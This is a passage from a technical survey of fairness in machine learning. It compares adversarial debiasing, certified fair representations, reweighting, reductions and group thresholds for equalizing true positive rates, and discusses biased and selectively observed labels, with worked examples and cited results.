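### How precisely can anyone measure the gap?

Even a direct measurement of the TPR gap is only an estimate, and its precision depends mostly on the smaller group of positives. With $n_0$ and $n_1$ positives in the two groups, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

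$$\mathrm{TPR}_0-\mathrm{TPR}_1\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{TPR}_0(1-\mathrm{TPR}_0)}{n_0}+\frac{\mathrm{TPR}_1(1-\mathrm{TPR}_1)}{n_1}}$$

For the two models that Zhang and colleagues tested on Adult, with 3,256 high-earning men and 590 high-earning women, the formula gives:

| Model | Men's TPR minus women's | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.2 points | 3.9 to 12.6 |
| With adversary | 1.1 points | −3.3 to 5.4 |

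The women account for about 85% of the variance, so adding more men would hardly help. Measuring the gap to within one point would require a test set with about 19,000 high earners of each sex.

Trying many settings and keeping the fairest-looking model makes the estimate of its fairness too optimistic. If the true gap is 5 points and the test set is the size of Adult's, a single test has a 3% chance of showing a gap below one point. A developer who trains 20 such models and tests each on a separate sample has a 48% chance of seeing at least one gap that small. Testing them all on the same records makes their errors similar and lowers this chance, but the selected result is still biased. The developer needs fresh records to evaluate the final choice.

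These intervals also apply to only one model at one threshold. An owner who releases a representation needs an upper bound on the gap for every classifier that others might build on it.

### Computing the best attacker exactly

LAFTR's bound sets such a limit through the statistical distance between the groups' representations, but an ordinary neural encoder gives no practical way to calculate that distance. Many different inputs can produce the same H, and nobody can list them all. Balunović and colleagues solve this with normalizing flows, which are networks that can run backwards. Their method uses one flow $f_a$ for each group, and every value h corresponds to exactly one possible input x in that group. If the density $p_a$ of the group's features is known, the density of its representations follows:

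$$\log p_{H,a}(h)=\log p_a(x)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial x}{\partial h}\right|,\qquad x=f_a^{-1}(h)$$

The second term accounts for how much the flow stretches or compresses the space around x. As before, the best attacker picks the group with the higher density at h. Sampling people from both densities gives an estimate of the distance Δ with a known margin of error. No attacker's balanced accuracy can exceed (1 + Δ)/2.

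On Adult, this limit was 61.1%, and the experimenters' attacker reached 59.6%. Accuracy on the income task was 84.4%, compared with 86.1% for LAFTR. The limit still allows acceptance rates to differ by 22 points, more than the ordinary model's 19-point difference in the earlier experiments on Adult. The limit is therefore useful mainly against users who would deliberately exploit the representation.

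Accuracy can fall much more when group and label are closely related. On data about violent crime in US communities, with race as the protected attribute, reducing the distance from 1.00 to 0.23 lowered accuracy from 85% to 69%. Dropping features to make the densities easier to estimate also lowered accuracy on the Heritage Health data, from 80.1% to 76.1%, before any fairness term was added.

The guarantee applies to the estimated densities of the features, not necessarily to the real ones. Balunović and colleagues prove that if each estimate is close enough to the truth, the distance between the real representations exceeds the calculated distance by only a small amount, but they acknowledge that this amount is often impossible to compute. In their experiments, trained attackers stayed below the calculated limits, but those attackers could have been too weak.

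The certificate covers demographic parity. The paper says that the same overall distance also bounds violations of equalized odds and equality of opportunity, but the representation that records whether Y and A match is a counterexample, with an overall distance of zero and a TPR gap that can be 100 points. A certificate for equality of opportunity would need the densities among people with Y = 1.

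### A certificate from counting

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, avoid estimating densities by allowing only a limited number of representations. Their encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions such as whether they are over 24 or have a degree. Everyone who ends up in the same leaf receives the same H. The best attacker's balanced accuracy is then a finite sum over leaves:

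$$\frac12\sum_h \max\big(P(h\mid A=0),\,P(h\mid A=1)\big)$$

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives the largest possible gap. The true probabilities are unknown, so the method replaces them with cautious estimates in three steps:

1. From the training records, it bounds each group's share of the population.
2. From records that played no part in building the tree, it calculates an upper confidence limit on each group's share in every leaf.
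3. From a third set of records, it bounds the average over leaves.

The steps together have at most a 5% chance of error. The resulting certificate holds whatever the shape of the data and whatever kind of classifier others train, as long as future people come from the same population as the sample.

In one example on the health data, a classifier had an accuracy of 79.3% and a measured acceptance gap of 26.2 points, below the certified upper limit of 39.1 points. The experimenters trained 24 classifiers on the same representation, including 12 trained to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below that limit. On the main tasks, the most accurate classifier built on a tree was at most 1.5 points less accurate than one trained on the original data.

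A stricter certificate reduces accuracy more. When Jovanović and colleagues transferred representations to a new health task, MSC2A3, accuracy was 71.3% with a certificate of 59 points and 63.0% with one of 12 points.

FARE can also certify equality of opportunity. The owner applies the same three steps only to people with Y = 1, and changes the tree's training so that it mixes the groups among those people. Jovanović and colleagues did this on the health data and obtained certificates fairly close to the measured gaps, though looser for the more accurate models. As with LAFTR, the certificate covers only the label used to select the people.

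### Choosing the limit in advance

The owner of a FARE representation learns the certified limit on the gap only after building it. FRG, a method from Luo and colleagues (October 2025), lets the owner choose the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level beforehand. It uses most of the records to propose one encoder, then trains a separate adversary on that fixed encoder and applies a statistical test to the adversary's guesses about people in the remaining records. If the upper confidence limit on the gap exceeds the owner's maximum, the method returns "no solution found". It does not test a second candidate on the same records, because with repeated attempts one would eventually pass by chance.

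This procedure deals directly with sampling error and with the risk of choosing a model that did well by chance. It still requires trust in an adversary, because the guarantee assumes the best possible one, which Luo and colleagues approximate with an ordinary trained network. An adversary is easier to train on a fixed encoder than during a min-max contest, but the face data show that it can still miss a great deal.

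They also tried a version without this assumption, using an upper bound on the information that H contains about A. To guarantee an acceptance gap of at most 20 points on Adult, the bound had to stay below 0.0044 nats. They judged this version impractical because its representations kept the gap near zero but were much less useful for prediction.

In experiments with a required confidence of 90%, the main method exceeded its limit in at most 2 of 20 trials in each setting. Twenty trials are too few to confirm that it meets the required confidence, since even a method with no failures in 20 could have a true failure rate of 14%. At moderate limits, the main method's predictions were about as good as those of methods without a guarantee. With a limit of 3.5 points and 99% confidence on Adult, the best area under the ROC curve was only 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

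All of these certificates concern demographic parity. An appendix explains how to certify equality of opportunity by running the method on people with Y = 1, but the experiments measure true positive rates without certifying them. FARE is the only one of the three methods with published certificates for equality of opportunity.

Those certificates come from a health dataset with more than 200,000 records. The Adult dataset would be far less suitable because it includes so few high-earning women. Suppose a tree sorts Adult's high earners into 20 equal leaves and hides sex perfectly, so that each leaf contains about 30 women and 163 men. FARE's upper limit on the women's share of a leaf would be about 25%, and it could not certify a gap below roughly 60 points. With five leaves, it could certify a gap as low as about 25 points, but so few leaves would discard much of the information about income.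 Certifying a gap of 5 points with 20 leaves would require records of about 65,000 high-earning women.

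## Does adversarial training do better than simpler ways of equalizing true positive rates?

When an organisation such as a bank uses one model for its own decisions, published comparisons show no general advantage for adversarial training, and several favour simpler methods. Without a second network, the bank can add a penalty to the loss, give some records more weight, or set a separate threshold for each group. Most of the comparisons measured demographic parity or equalized odds, however, so there is less evidence about equality of opportunity than the number of experiments suggests. An organisation that releases a representation H has fewer options, because it needs a method that acts on H, and adversarial training is one of the few available.

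### The simpler methods

The most direct approach is to penalize the difference between the groups' mean scores among positives, but this penalty can be zero even when the true positive rates differ at the bank's threshold.

In *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, Shen and colleagues penalize the difference in losses instead. For equality of opportunity with two groups, their objective becomes

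$$L_Y+\lambda\,\big|L_{1,0}-L_{1,1}\big|$$

where $L_{1,a}$ is the average cross-entropy of people with Y = 1 in group a. (Shen and colleagues add a similar term for every class, so with two classes their full version targets equalized odds.) A positive's cross-entropy is −log R, and they treat its average as an approximation of −log TPR, so that equal losses should mean roughly equal true positive rates.

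The approximation can be poor. Suppose every reliable borrower in the first group scores 0.723, while in the second group half score 0.95 and half 0.55. The average loss is about 0.32 in both groups, so the penalty is practically zero, but at a threshold of 0.7 the true positive rates are 100% and 50%. An adversary that received the scores could identify every borrower's group. The main theoretical advantage of an adversary over a penalty on averages is that it can detect any difference between the score distributions.

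The loss difference also reweights the positives in each batch. Those in the group with the higher loss gain weight λ, and those in the other group lose the same amount. If λ is larger than the share of the batch made up by the lower-loss group's positives, their weight becomes negative, and training makes the predictions for them worse.

Other methods fix the weights in advance. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, give each positive in group a the weight

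$$w_a=\frac{n_1}{2\,n_{1,a}}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of positives and $n_{1,a}$ the number of them in group a. Negatives keep a weight of 1. With the proportions of the Adult test records, each high-earning woman counts 3.3 times and each high-earning man 0.59 times, so the two groups of high earners carry equal weight.

This formula does not measure the TPR gap. After the weighting, high earners make up 28% of the women but 20% of the men. A flexible model might therefore raise women's scores so much that the gap reverses.

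The reductions method, which Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018, adjusts the weights as training proceeds. It trains a model, measures the TPR gap, raises the cost of refusing reliable borrowers in the disadvantaged group, and trains again. After many rounds it combines the models, and chance determines which of them decides on a given applicant. If the method tolerates no gap, it amounts to

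$$\min_Q\;\max_{|\mu|\le B}\;\;\mathrm{Err}(Q)+\mu\,(\mathrm{TPR}_0-\mathrm{TPR}_1)$$

for two groups, where Q is the mixture of models, Err its error rate, and B a limit on μ. This is a min-max problem like adversarial training, but the predictor's opponent is a single number, μ, instead of a network. The worst μ for the predictor turns the second term into B times the TPR gap. An optimal LAFTR adversary that received only the decisions would impose the same penalty. The reductions method is easier to run, and it works with any learning algorithm that accepts weighted records, including decision trees.

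Group thresholds leave training alone and correct the finished model's decisions, as Hardt and colleagues proposed.

| Method | What it changes | What sets its strength | Needs A for each new applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | The loss, through a second network | λ | No |
| Penalty on scores or losses | The loss | λ | No |
| Reweighting | The weight of each record, once | Nothing | No |
| Reductions | The weight of each record, every round | Tolerated gap | No |
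| Group thresholds | Only the decisions | Tolerated gap | Yes |

### Results on text

Han, Baldwin and Cohn compared reweighting with adversaries on Moji and Bios, the collections of tweets and biographies described earlier. They weighted every class, not only one favourable label, and measured the root mean square of the TPR gaps over all classes. The groups in this version of Bios are women and men. Accuracy and gaps are in percent, and training time is relative to the ordinary model:

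| Method | Moji: accuracy | Moji: gap | Moji: time | Bios: accuracy | Bios: gap | Bios: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 31.0 ± 0.3 | 1 | 82.3 | 16.0 ± 0.5 | 1 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 22.2 ± 3.7 | 36 | 81.1 | 12.7 ± 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Several adversaries | 74.5 | 18.5 ± 2.0 | 109 | 81.1 | 12.6 ± 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Reweighting | 74.0 | 21.5 ± 0.4 | 0.8 | 79.4 | 9.7 ± 0.6 | 0.7 |

Neither adversarial training nor reweighting was better on both Moji and Bios. On Moji, reweighting did about as well as a single adversary in a small fraction of the time, but several adversaries left a somewhat smaller gap in true positive rates. On Bios, reweighting left the smallest gap but lost more accuracy.

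The same paper tested a network that receives the author's group as an input, both in training and in use. Without reweighting, this network more than doubled the gap on Moji, to 65.2 points. With reweighting, it reduced the gap to 13.8 points and reached 74.9% accuracy, better than any method in the table. An organisation that knows the group and is allowed to use it can therefore get worse results from methods that ignore it.

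Shen and colleagues used the same two datasets and averaged their results over ten runs. Their adversarial baseline had three adversaries, with a constraint that encourages them to learn different features. Their reweighting method gives equal weight to every combination of class and group. FairBatch, an adaptive resampling method, changes how often each combination appears in the batches according to the gap measured so far.

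| Method | Moji: accuracy | Moji: gap | Bios: accuracy | Bios: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 40.2 ± 1.2 | 82.2 | 16.7 ± 0.5 |
| Three adversaries | 74.5 | 30.6 ± 2.9 | 79.7 | 16.8 ± 0.9 |
| Reweighting | 76.2 | 14.7 ± 0.9 | 76.2 | 8.6 ± 0.5 |
| Adaptive resampling | 75.8 | 15.4 ± 3.1 | 81.8 | 10.8 ± 1.0 |
| Loss difference | 75.0 | 10.8 ± 1.4 | 81.5 | 12.8 ± 0.4 |

Here the adversaries did clearly worse than every alternative. On Bios, they lowered accuracy by 2.5 points without narrowing the gap in true positive rates. The loss difference left the smallest gap on Moji, and adaptive resampling gave the better balance between accuracy and the gap on Bios.

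All the methods improved accuracy on Moji because the training tweets link dialect with sentiment, while the test set that Shen and colleagues built contains all four combinations of dialect and sentiment equally often. A model that relies less on dialect therefore makes fewer mistakes on the test. A lender whose future applicants resemble its past ones should not expect the same improvement.

The adversary may have done poorly largely because of tuning. A year earlier, Han, Baldwin and Cohn used a similar set of adversaries and cut the gap by 40% on Moji and 21% on Bios. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, the adversaries cut it by 24% on Moji and made no difference on Bios. Shen and colleagues note that a later toolkit got better results from adversarial training by tuning more. In the experiments with class-specific adversaries described earlier, even an ordinary adversary left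 a gap of only 7.1 points on Moji, less than the loss difference did. Those experiments used the fairest model within a 5% loss of accuracy, whereas Shen and colleagues kept accuracy as close as possible to its best value. The ranking of the methods thus depends on how much they are tuned and how the final model is selected. For a developer with little time to tune, the simpler methods are the safer choice.

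### Benchmarks on tables and images

Grari, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Fairness Road*, call adversarial training the most powerful framework for settings where a developer can change how the model is trained. One of the three works they cite for this claim, by Zhang and colleagues, compares its adversary only with an ordinary model and an earlier adversarial method.

The largest benchmark of training methods, *FFB* by Han, Chi and colleagues, suggests the opposite. They carried out 45,079 training runs, mainly on 14 datasets of tables and images. They prepared the data the same way for every method, because differences in preparation had made earlier results hard to compare. Accuracies reported for the Adult dataset in earlier papers differ by as much as 17 points.

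The benchmark includes LAFTR and an adversary that receives the model's predictions, both trained with gradient reversal. The prediction-level adversary's results were scattered across datasets, with no consistent trade-off between accuracy and fairness. A larger fairness weight produced a fairer model for most methods, but it gave little control over the fairness of models trained with this adversary. LAFTR was more predictable, and its fairness varied least during training.

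A penalty called HSIC (Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion) gave the best overall trade-off, though it did less well on images. It measures the statistical dependence between scores and group directly from the records, including dependence that a difference in means would miss. It therefore offers much of the adversary's theoretical advantage without a second network to train.

These findings apply to equality of opportunity only by analogy. The benchmark records TPR gaps, and one of its penalties is meant to reduce them, but its main comparison of trade-offs uses the gap in acceptance rates and a related measure of distance between the groups' score distributions. The descriptions of its adversaries don't mention conditioning on the true label, and an adversary without that condition targets demographic parity. The instability would probably also occur when training for equality of opportunity,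 because an adversary that sees only positives has fewer records and noisier gradients.

A smaller test on Adult also found the adversary unstable. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compares adversarial debiasing with a new penalty on the dependence between predictions and sex:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in acceptance rates | Violation of the error-rate criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 81.6 ± 1.3 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
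| New penalty | 83.0 ± 0.5 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 2.4 ± 1.2 |
| Penalty for demographic parity | 82.4 ± 0.4 | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 20.2 ± 1.1 |

An ordinary model in *FFB* had an acceptance gap of 16.7 points on Adult, so this adversary barely reduced the gap on average. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against a well-tuned adversary. The last row shows another model that nearly satisfies demographic parity but has very unequal error rates.

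A more recent adversarial method has published TPR gaps on a large set of tasks. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack and colleagues) describes FairTFM, a network trained once on 300,000 artificial tables. To use it, a bank supplies labelled records of past borrowers, including their group, and the network then scores new applicants without further training and without their group. During the original training, a second output tries to predict the group, and gradient reversal pushes the network to hide it. The experimenters averaged the results over 120 tasks from US census surveys, which combine five prediction problems, three protected attributes and eight states:

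| Model | Accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2.5, without a fairness term | 77.0% | 9.8 points |
| XGBoost, without a fairness term | 74.4% | 9.7 points |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 9.4 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 6.5 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1% | 5.1 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 2.5 points |

The weight λ controlled the outcome here, unlike in *FFB*. FairTFM with λ = 0.7 was as accurate as logistic regression and had a gap about a third smaller. The adversary received records with either label, so it did not target true positive rates specifically.

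FairTFM had mixed results against the reductions method. On income data from Alabama, FairTFM's trade-off between accuracy and TPR gap was as good or better when sex was the protected attribute, but the reductions method did better for age. On 12 other tasks, the reductions method lowered XGBoost's area under the ROC curve from 0.80 to about 0.70, while FairTFM with λ = 0.7 stayed at 0.80. This difference may be partly because the reductions method is built to make decisions, not to rank people.

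FairTFM's strongest advantage is convenience, since one network serves many tasks. But it starts from a deliberately small network, and TabPFN v2.5 is four points more accurate than the most accurate version in the table. A bank that is allowed to use group membership could set a separate threshold for each group on TabPFN's scores, giving up some of that accuracy to close the gap in true positive rates.

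### A level comparison with group thresholds

Cruz and Hardt argue that two common mistakes had made group thresholds look worse than they are: comparing methods at different levels of unfairness, and comparing methods that use different underlying models. Suppose a neural network trained for fairness is 82% accurate with a 3-point violation of equalized odds, and group thresholds on a logistic regression are 80% accurate with no violation. The thresholds meet a stricter requirement, and the network may predict better than logistic regression even without fairness training, so the 2-point gap doesn't show that fairness training loses less accuracy.

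To remove the first difference, Cruz and Hardt allow the thresholds the same violation r as the method they are compared with. Each group gets its own pair of true and false positive rates on or below its ROC curve, and these rates may differ between groups by at most r. Finding the best rates is again a linear program. Equality of opportunity would require only the limit on the true positive rates.

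The second difference requires a step called unprocessing, which takes the scores of a model trained for fairness and picks the threshold in each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. The result is the most accurate unconstrained model that those scores allow. Researchers can then compare it with other unconstrained models, or choose new thresholds that allow any desired level of fairness violation. In the example, the same network would supply the scores for both sides of the comparison.

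The main experiments used five large census datasets, with race in four groups as the protected attribute. Cruz and Hardt paired four standard types of model with five fairness methods wherever the two were compatible. Including the standard models alone, this gave 20 combinations. They trained 50 versions of each, or 1,000 models per dataset. Additional tests with two racial groups and with medical survey data brought the total to 11,000 models.

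On each dataset, they unprocessed all 1,000 models, chose the one most accurate on validation records without regard to fairness, and set separate thresholds on its scores for each group. At every level of fairness violation, these thresholds matched or beat all the other models on test records, within 95% confidence intervals. One trained model was enough to produce the whole trade-off curve. The most elaborate competing method, reductions with repeated weight updates, took about ten times as long to train as its base model.

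Fair training sometimes helped in these experiments by producing better scores. On three of the five census datasets, the most accurate scores came from gradient-boosted trees combined with a fairness method. Applying thresholds to those scores then equalized the error rates as well as any other method did.

The experiments tested neither adversarial debiasing nor LAFTR. They also concern equalized odds and use tabular data, on which gradient-boosted trees probably come close to the ideal score. The theorem of Hardt and colleagues partly makes up for these limits, because it shows that no training method can do better than group thresholds on an ideal score, whether the goal is equalized odds or equality of opportunity. Adversarial training could still do better where scores are far from ideal, which is more likely with images and text.

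There is little evidence on images, but it also favours thresholds. Jang, Shi and Wang (2021), in *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification*, estimate the distribution of scores for each combination of group and true label, and search for the two thresholds, one for each group, that best balance errors and fairness. They applied this to a network that predicts whether people find a face attractive, with gender as the protected attribute. The thresholds moved from 0.5 in both groups to about 0.65 in one and 0.35 in the other. The TPR gap fell from 28.2 to 1.8 points and the gap in false positive rates from 23.5 to 1.4, while accuracy fell by 2.2%.

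On this and three other datasets, Jang and colleagues report that their method did as well as or better than several others, including LAFTR and the method of Zhang and colleagues. They were testing their own method, which uses each person's group. It also works poorly when nearly all of a model's scores are close to 0 or 1, because the score distributions are then hard to estimate.

Other work finds little difference between the two approaches. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested a small model that adjusts the output of a finished one. This method's accuracy was within 0.1 points of adversarial debiasing's on all three datasets, for example 77.95% against 78.02% on Adult. The paper measured fairness by the ratio of acceptance rates. Combining the approaches does not seem to help much. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier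 in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), models trained for fairness and then corrected mostly performed between the two methods used alone.

Thresholds can also widen a gap that was small to begin with. In Narla's tests, this happened in three of the four cases where the gap in acceptance rates started below 5 points. A bank should therefore measure its TPR gap on fresh records before and after any correction.

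### Deciding without knowing the group

The strongest practical argument for training is that, unlike group thresholds, the finished model does not need A for new applicants. But a model that never receives the group may still infer it. The best rule that uses only the features X shows why. Let r(x) be the chance that someone with features x repays, and π(x) the share of repaying people with those features who belong to the second group (A = 1). Let $c_a$ be the share of all applicants who belong to group a and would repay. With the invented bank's break-even point of 0.7, the most profitable rule under equality of opportunity accepts an applicant when

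$$r(x)-0.7\;>\;\mu\,r(x)\left(\frac{\pi(x)}{c_1}-\frac{1-\pi(x)}{c_0}\right)$$

where the number μ takes whatever value equalizes the true positive rates. The rule depends on π(x), a guess at the applicant's group. The invented bank has $c_0$ = 0.25 and $c_1$ = 0.2. If μ is −1/60, people whose features clearly indicate the first group need a repayment chance above 0.75, and those who clearly appear to belong to the second need one above 0.646. These are the thresholds from the earlier example in which the bank knew everyone's group. A person whose features give no clue needs 0.7.

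Training a model to maximize profit while equalizing true positive rates pushes it to treat people differently depending on the group their features suggest. When the features reveal less about the group, the model can do less to close the gap in true positive rates without losing accuracy.

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found this behaviour in real networks. They trained image classifiers on photos of faces with a penalty for violating demographic parity, using 72 pairs of a target and a protected attribute and 12 penalty weights for each pair. They then tried to predict the protected attribute from the last layer. In 71 of the 72 pairs, these predictions tended to become more accurate as the penalty grew and the classifier's decisions became fairer, and in 62 the trend was statistically significant. In one case, accuracy in predicting gender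 rose by more than 8%, to 98%.

To see what such a network might be doing, they built one that uses the group openly. It has one output f(x) for the task and another g(x) for the group, and accepts a person when

$$f(x)+a_1\,g(x)+a_2>0$$

If g(x) is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, this rule applies a threshold of −a₂ to the first group and −a₂ − a₁ to the second. Both outputs are weighted sums of the same last layer, so they can be merged into one, giving the finished network the same structure as an ordinary classifier. Its accuracy was close to that of thresholds that use the true group. On some tasks, its decisions also closely matched those of the networks trained with the penalty. Lohaus and colleagues could identify people who would have received a favourable decision from the penalized network if their apparent gender had been different.

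They did not run this analysis on adversarial methods, and they do not expect the same result where adversarial training makes the group hard to detect from the last layer. That expectation does not cover methods like that of Zhang and colleagues, in which the adversary receives only the score R, so the hidden layers can still encode the group. The model in their first demonstration used A directly.

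Even with an adversary on the representation H, earlier layers can still infer the group and process people differently. Lohaus and colleagues leave this problem open. In LAFTR's published experiments, the encoder received the group directly. When the goal is equality of opportunity, the adversary hides the group only among people with positive labels, so H may still reveal it for everyone else.

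Whether such treatment is lawful depends on the country and the field. US law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of their group) from disparate impact (harming a group through an apparently neutral practice). A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, even as a remedy for past inequality. Lohaus and colleagues argue that using networks that infer the group and adjust for it is also disparate treatment, and probably unlawful in many US settings. This is their interpretation, not a court ruling. They note that EU law leaves more room for correcting indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when this is strictly necessary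 to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. That permission concerns the data used to build and test a system and does not settle whether a decision may depend on a person's group.

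## When is a model with equal true positive rates still unfair?

A bank's model may have equal true positive rates across groups and still be called unfair. The bank's records may be wrong or incomplete, so that the rates are equal only in the recorded data. Even with perfect records, equal rates may be the wrong goal, or achieving them may leave people worse off than before.

### Wrong labels

A model learns from the recorded label, which may differ from what a person deserves. For example, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) note in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, particularly minor drug use, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk that Black defendants will reoffend.

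Equal true positive rates on such labels can hide a large gap. Suppose that two groups of 100 job applicants each contain 50 good workers. Past managers recognized all 50 in the first group but only 30 in the second, mostly people with conventional CVs. A model accepts 80% of the recognized good workers in each group, which is 40 and 24 people. If it also accepts only four of the 20 whom the managers overlooked, it accepts 28 of the 50 good workers in the second group, or 56%, compared with 80% in the first.

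The damage depends on which good workers the managers overlooked. If they had missed 20 at random, the model would accept about 80% of those too, and the actual true positive rates would match. Random mislabelling therefore preserves equality of opportunity, even when it makes the model much less accurate.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, used this fact to prove that the criterion can repair a model. Their result needs these conditions:

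- **Equal groups in truth:** The best possible classifier accepts the same share of each group. For every person, whatever the features, it is wrong with the same probability ε. The base rates are therefore equal.
- **Random damage to one group's records:** The records of the first group are accurate. In the second, which makes up a share r of the population, a deserving person stays in the records with probability β₁ and an undeserving one with probability β₀. Each deserving person who stays is then mislabelled as undeserving with probability ν.
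- **Enough clean data:** Two inequalities hold:

$$(1-r)(1-2\varepsilon)+r\big[(1-\varepsilon)\beta_1(1-2\nu)-\varepsilon\beta_0\big]>0$$

$$(1-r)(1-2\varepsilon)+r\big[(1-\varepsilon)\beta_0-\varepsilon\beta_1(1-2\nu)\big]>0$$

The first inequality ensures that refusing everybody does not produce fewer errors on the damaged records than the best classifier. The second does the same for accepting everybody. Both inequalities hold for any amount of damage short of total if r is at most 1/4 and ε is below 1/3, or if r is at most 1/3 and ε is below 1/4. Under these conditions, among classifiers with equal recorded true positive rates, the one with the fewest recorded errors is the best classifier for the true labels.

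An example shows why. Take 600 people in the first group and 200 in the second. The best classifier accepts half of each group and is wrong 10% of the time. Nobody is missing from the records, but 60% of the deserving people in the second group are mislabelled:

| Second group | Truly deserving | Recorded as deserving | Recorded as undeserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people the best classifier accepts | 90 | 36 | 64 |
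| 100 people it refuses | 10 | 4 | 96 |

On these records, the best classifier makes 68 apparent errors in the second group, while refusing everyone there makes only 40, so ordinary training would refuse the whole group. Equality of opportunity rules this out unless the model also refuses everyone in the first group, which would add 240 errors there. The best classifier satisfies the criterion because its recorded true positive rate is 90% in both groups (270 of 300 in the first and 36 of 40 in the second).

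Equalized odds would exclude the best classifier here because the recorded false positive rate is 40% in the second group and 10% in the first. The second group's rate is higher because people wrongly labelled negative count as false positives. Reweighting that group's positives corrects for missing records or wrong labels alone, but can fail when both occur together.

Blum and Stangl are wrong to dismiss demographic parity under all their models of bias, because it can work when the only bias is mislabelling. Changing labels does not change who is in the data, so the best classifier still accepts half of each group. It remains the optimum under demographic parity if the same inequality holds as for equality of opportunity. Demographic parity does fail when deserving people are missing from the data.

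*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to arbitrary data distributions, provided that the best classifier of the chosen type is fair on the true data and robust in a sense the paper defines. This supports the criterion even for someone who cares only about accuracy. But the result assumes unlimited data and an exact solution of the constrained problem, which adversarial training with a finite λ does not provide. It also does not cover cases where managers overlook a particular kind of good worker.

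### Labels only for people accepted before

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Its records contain no true label for the applicants it refused, so neither a threshold rule nor an adversary can account for the reliable borrowers among them.

Suppose that each group contains 100 reliable applicants, 60 with high scores and 40 with middling ones. The bank used to lend to all of them in the first group, but only to the 60 high scorers and ten of the middling ones in the second. It now wants to lend only to high scorers, which would give both groups a true positive rate of 60%. Among past borrowers, though, the rate would be 60 out of 100 in the first group and 60 out of 70, or 86%, in the second, so the new rule appears to favour the second group. If the bank closes this gap by refusing 18 of the second group's high scorers, the rate among past borrowers becomes 60%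 in both groups, but the second group's rate among all its reliable applicants falls to 42%.

If past decision-makers held one group to a stricter standard, its deserving members in the records have unusually high scores. Kallus and Zhou (2018) prove in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that, under certain conditions on the score distributions, thresholds that equalize the recorded true positive rates then give that group a lower true positive rate in the population. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, this happened whenever the shared recorded rate was between 58% and 95%.

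They also studied New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and searched pedestrians. The favourable label was innocence, meaning that a search for a weapon would find none. Kallus and Zhou trained a model to choose whom to search and set thresholds so that it would wrongly target 11% of the innocent people in each group among past stops. They then estimated the rates for the city's whole population:

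| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, past stops | Innocent people wrongly targeted, whole city |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

The estimates for the city assume that, within each precinct and racial group, the people police stopped were similar in their other features to the people they did not stop. If officers chose people who looked suspicious in ways recorded in the data, the true rates could be different.

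The remedy is to weight each labelled person by the inverse of their probability of entering the records. In the loan example, the bank had lent to a quarter of the second group's reliable middling scorers, so each of the ten counts four times. The new rule's estimated true positive rate then becomes 60 out of 100, which is correct. The same weights could be used in an adversary's loss.

Weighting requires data on the features of refused applicants, and it assumes that past decisions depended only on features in the data. That assumption can fail if a loan officer relied on a personal impression or if applicants chose to borrow elsewhere. The method also fails for groups in which the bank refused everyone. If it had refused all 40 of the middling scorers, there would be no approved applicants among them to give extra weight to.

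### Two explanations for the same numbers

Better records do not settle every dispute, because the criterion is oblivious, meaning that checking it requires only the true label Y, the group A and the model's output. In the full version of *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt and colleagues construct two situations that match on all three but seem to call for different judgements. They code both A and Y as −1 or 1 and put half of the applicants in each group.

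In one situation, the bank profiles people. Of the applicants with A = 1, 88% repay, against 12% of those with A = −1. The bank knows each person's financial record, X₂, which equals Y plus random noise with a standard deviation of one. It also has a feature that reveals the group, such as the language spoken at home. The most accurate score is

$$R^*=A+X_2$$

Two people with identical financial records therefore get different scores because of their group. A score based only on the financial record, X₂, would satisfy equalized odds, since the record depends on the group only through Y.

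In the other, the bank uses one feature X₃, such as wealth, and the chance of repayment depends on wealth alone:

$$P(Y=1\mid X_3)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2X_3}},\qquad R^*=X_3$$

Equally wealthy people get equal scores, but the scoring violates equalized odds because wealth is distributed differently in the two groups. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is X₃ − A, which gives equally wealthy people different scores depending on their group.

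Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of wealth so that repayment Y, group A and the most accurate score R* have the same joint distribution in both cases. In both, at a threshold of zero, R* gives true positive rates of 98% for one group and 50% for the other, while the corrected score gives 84% for both groups. An adversary that receives the scores and groups of people who repay would also get identical data, although making the groups indistinguishable means ending profiling at one bank and introducing group adjustments at the other.

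Distinguishing the cases requires knowing how the features and outcomes come about. Hardt and colleagues accept this and treat a violation as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of discrimination. Investigation may not settle the dispute, because if the wealth gap is itself the product of past discrimination, many people will not consider the second bank's original score fair.

### Unequal rates under a single standard

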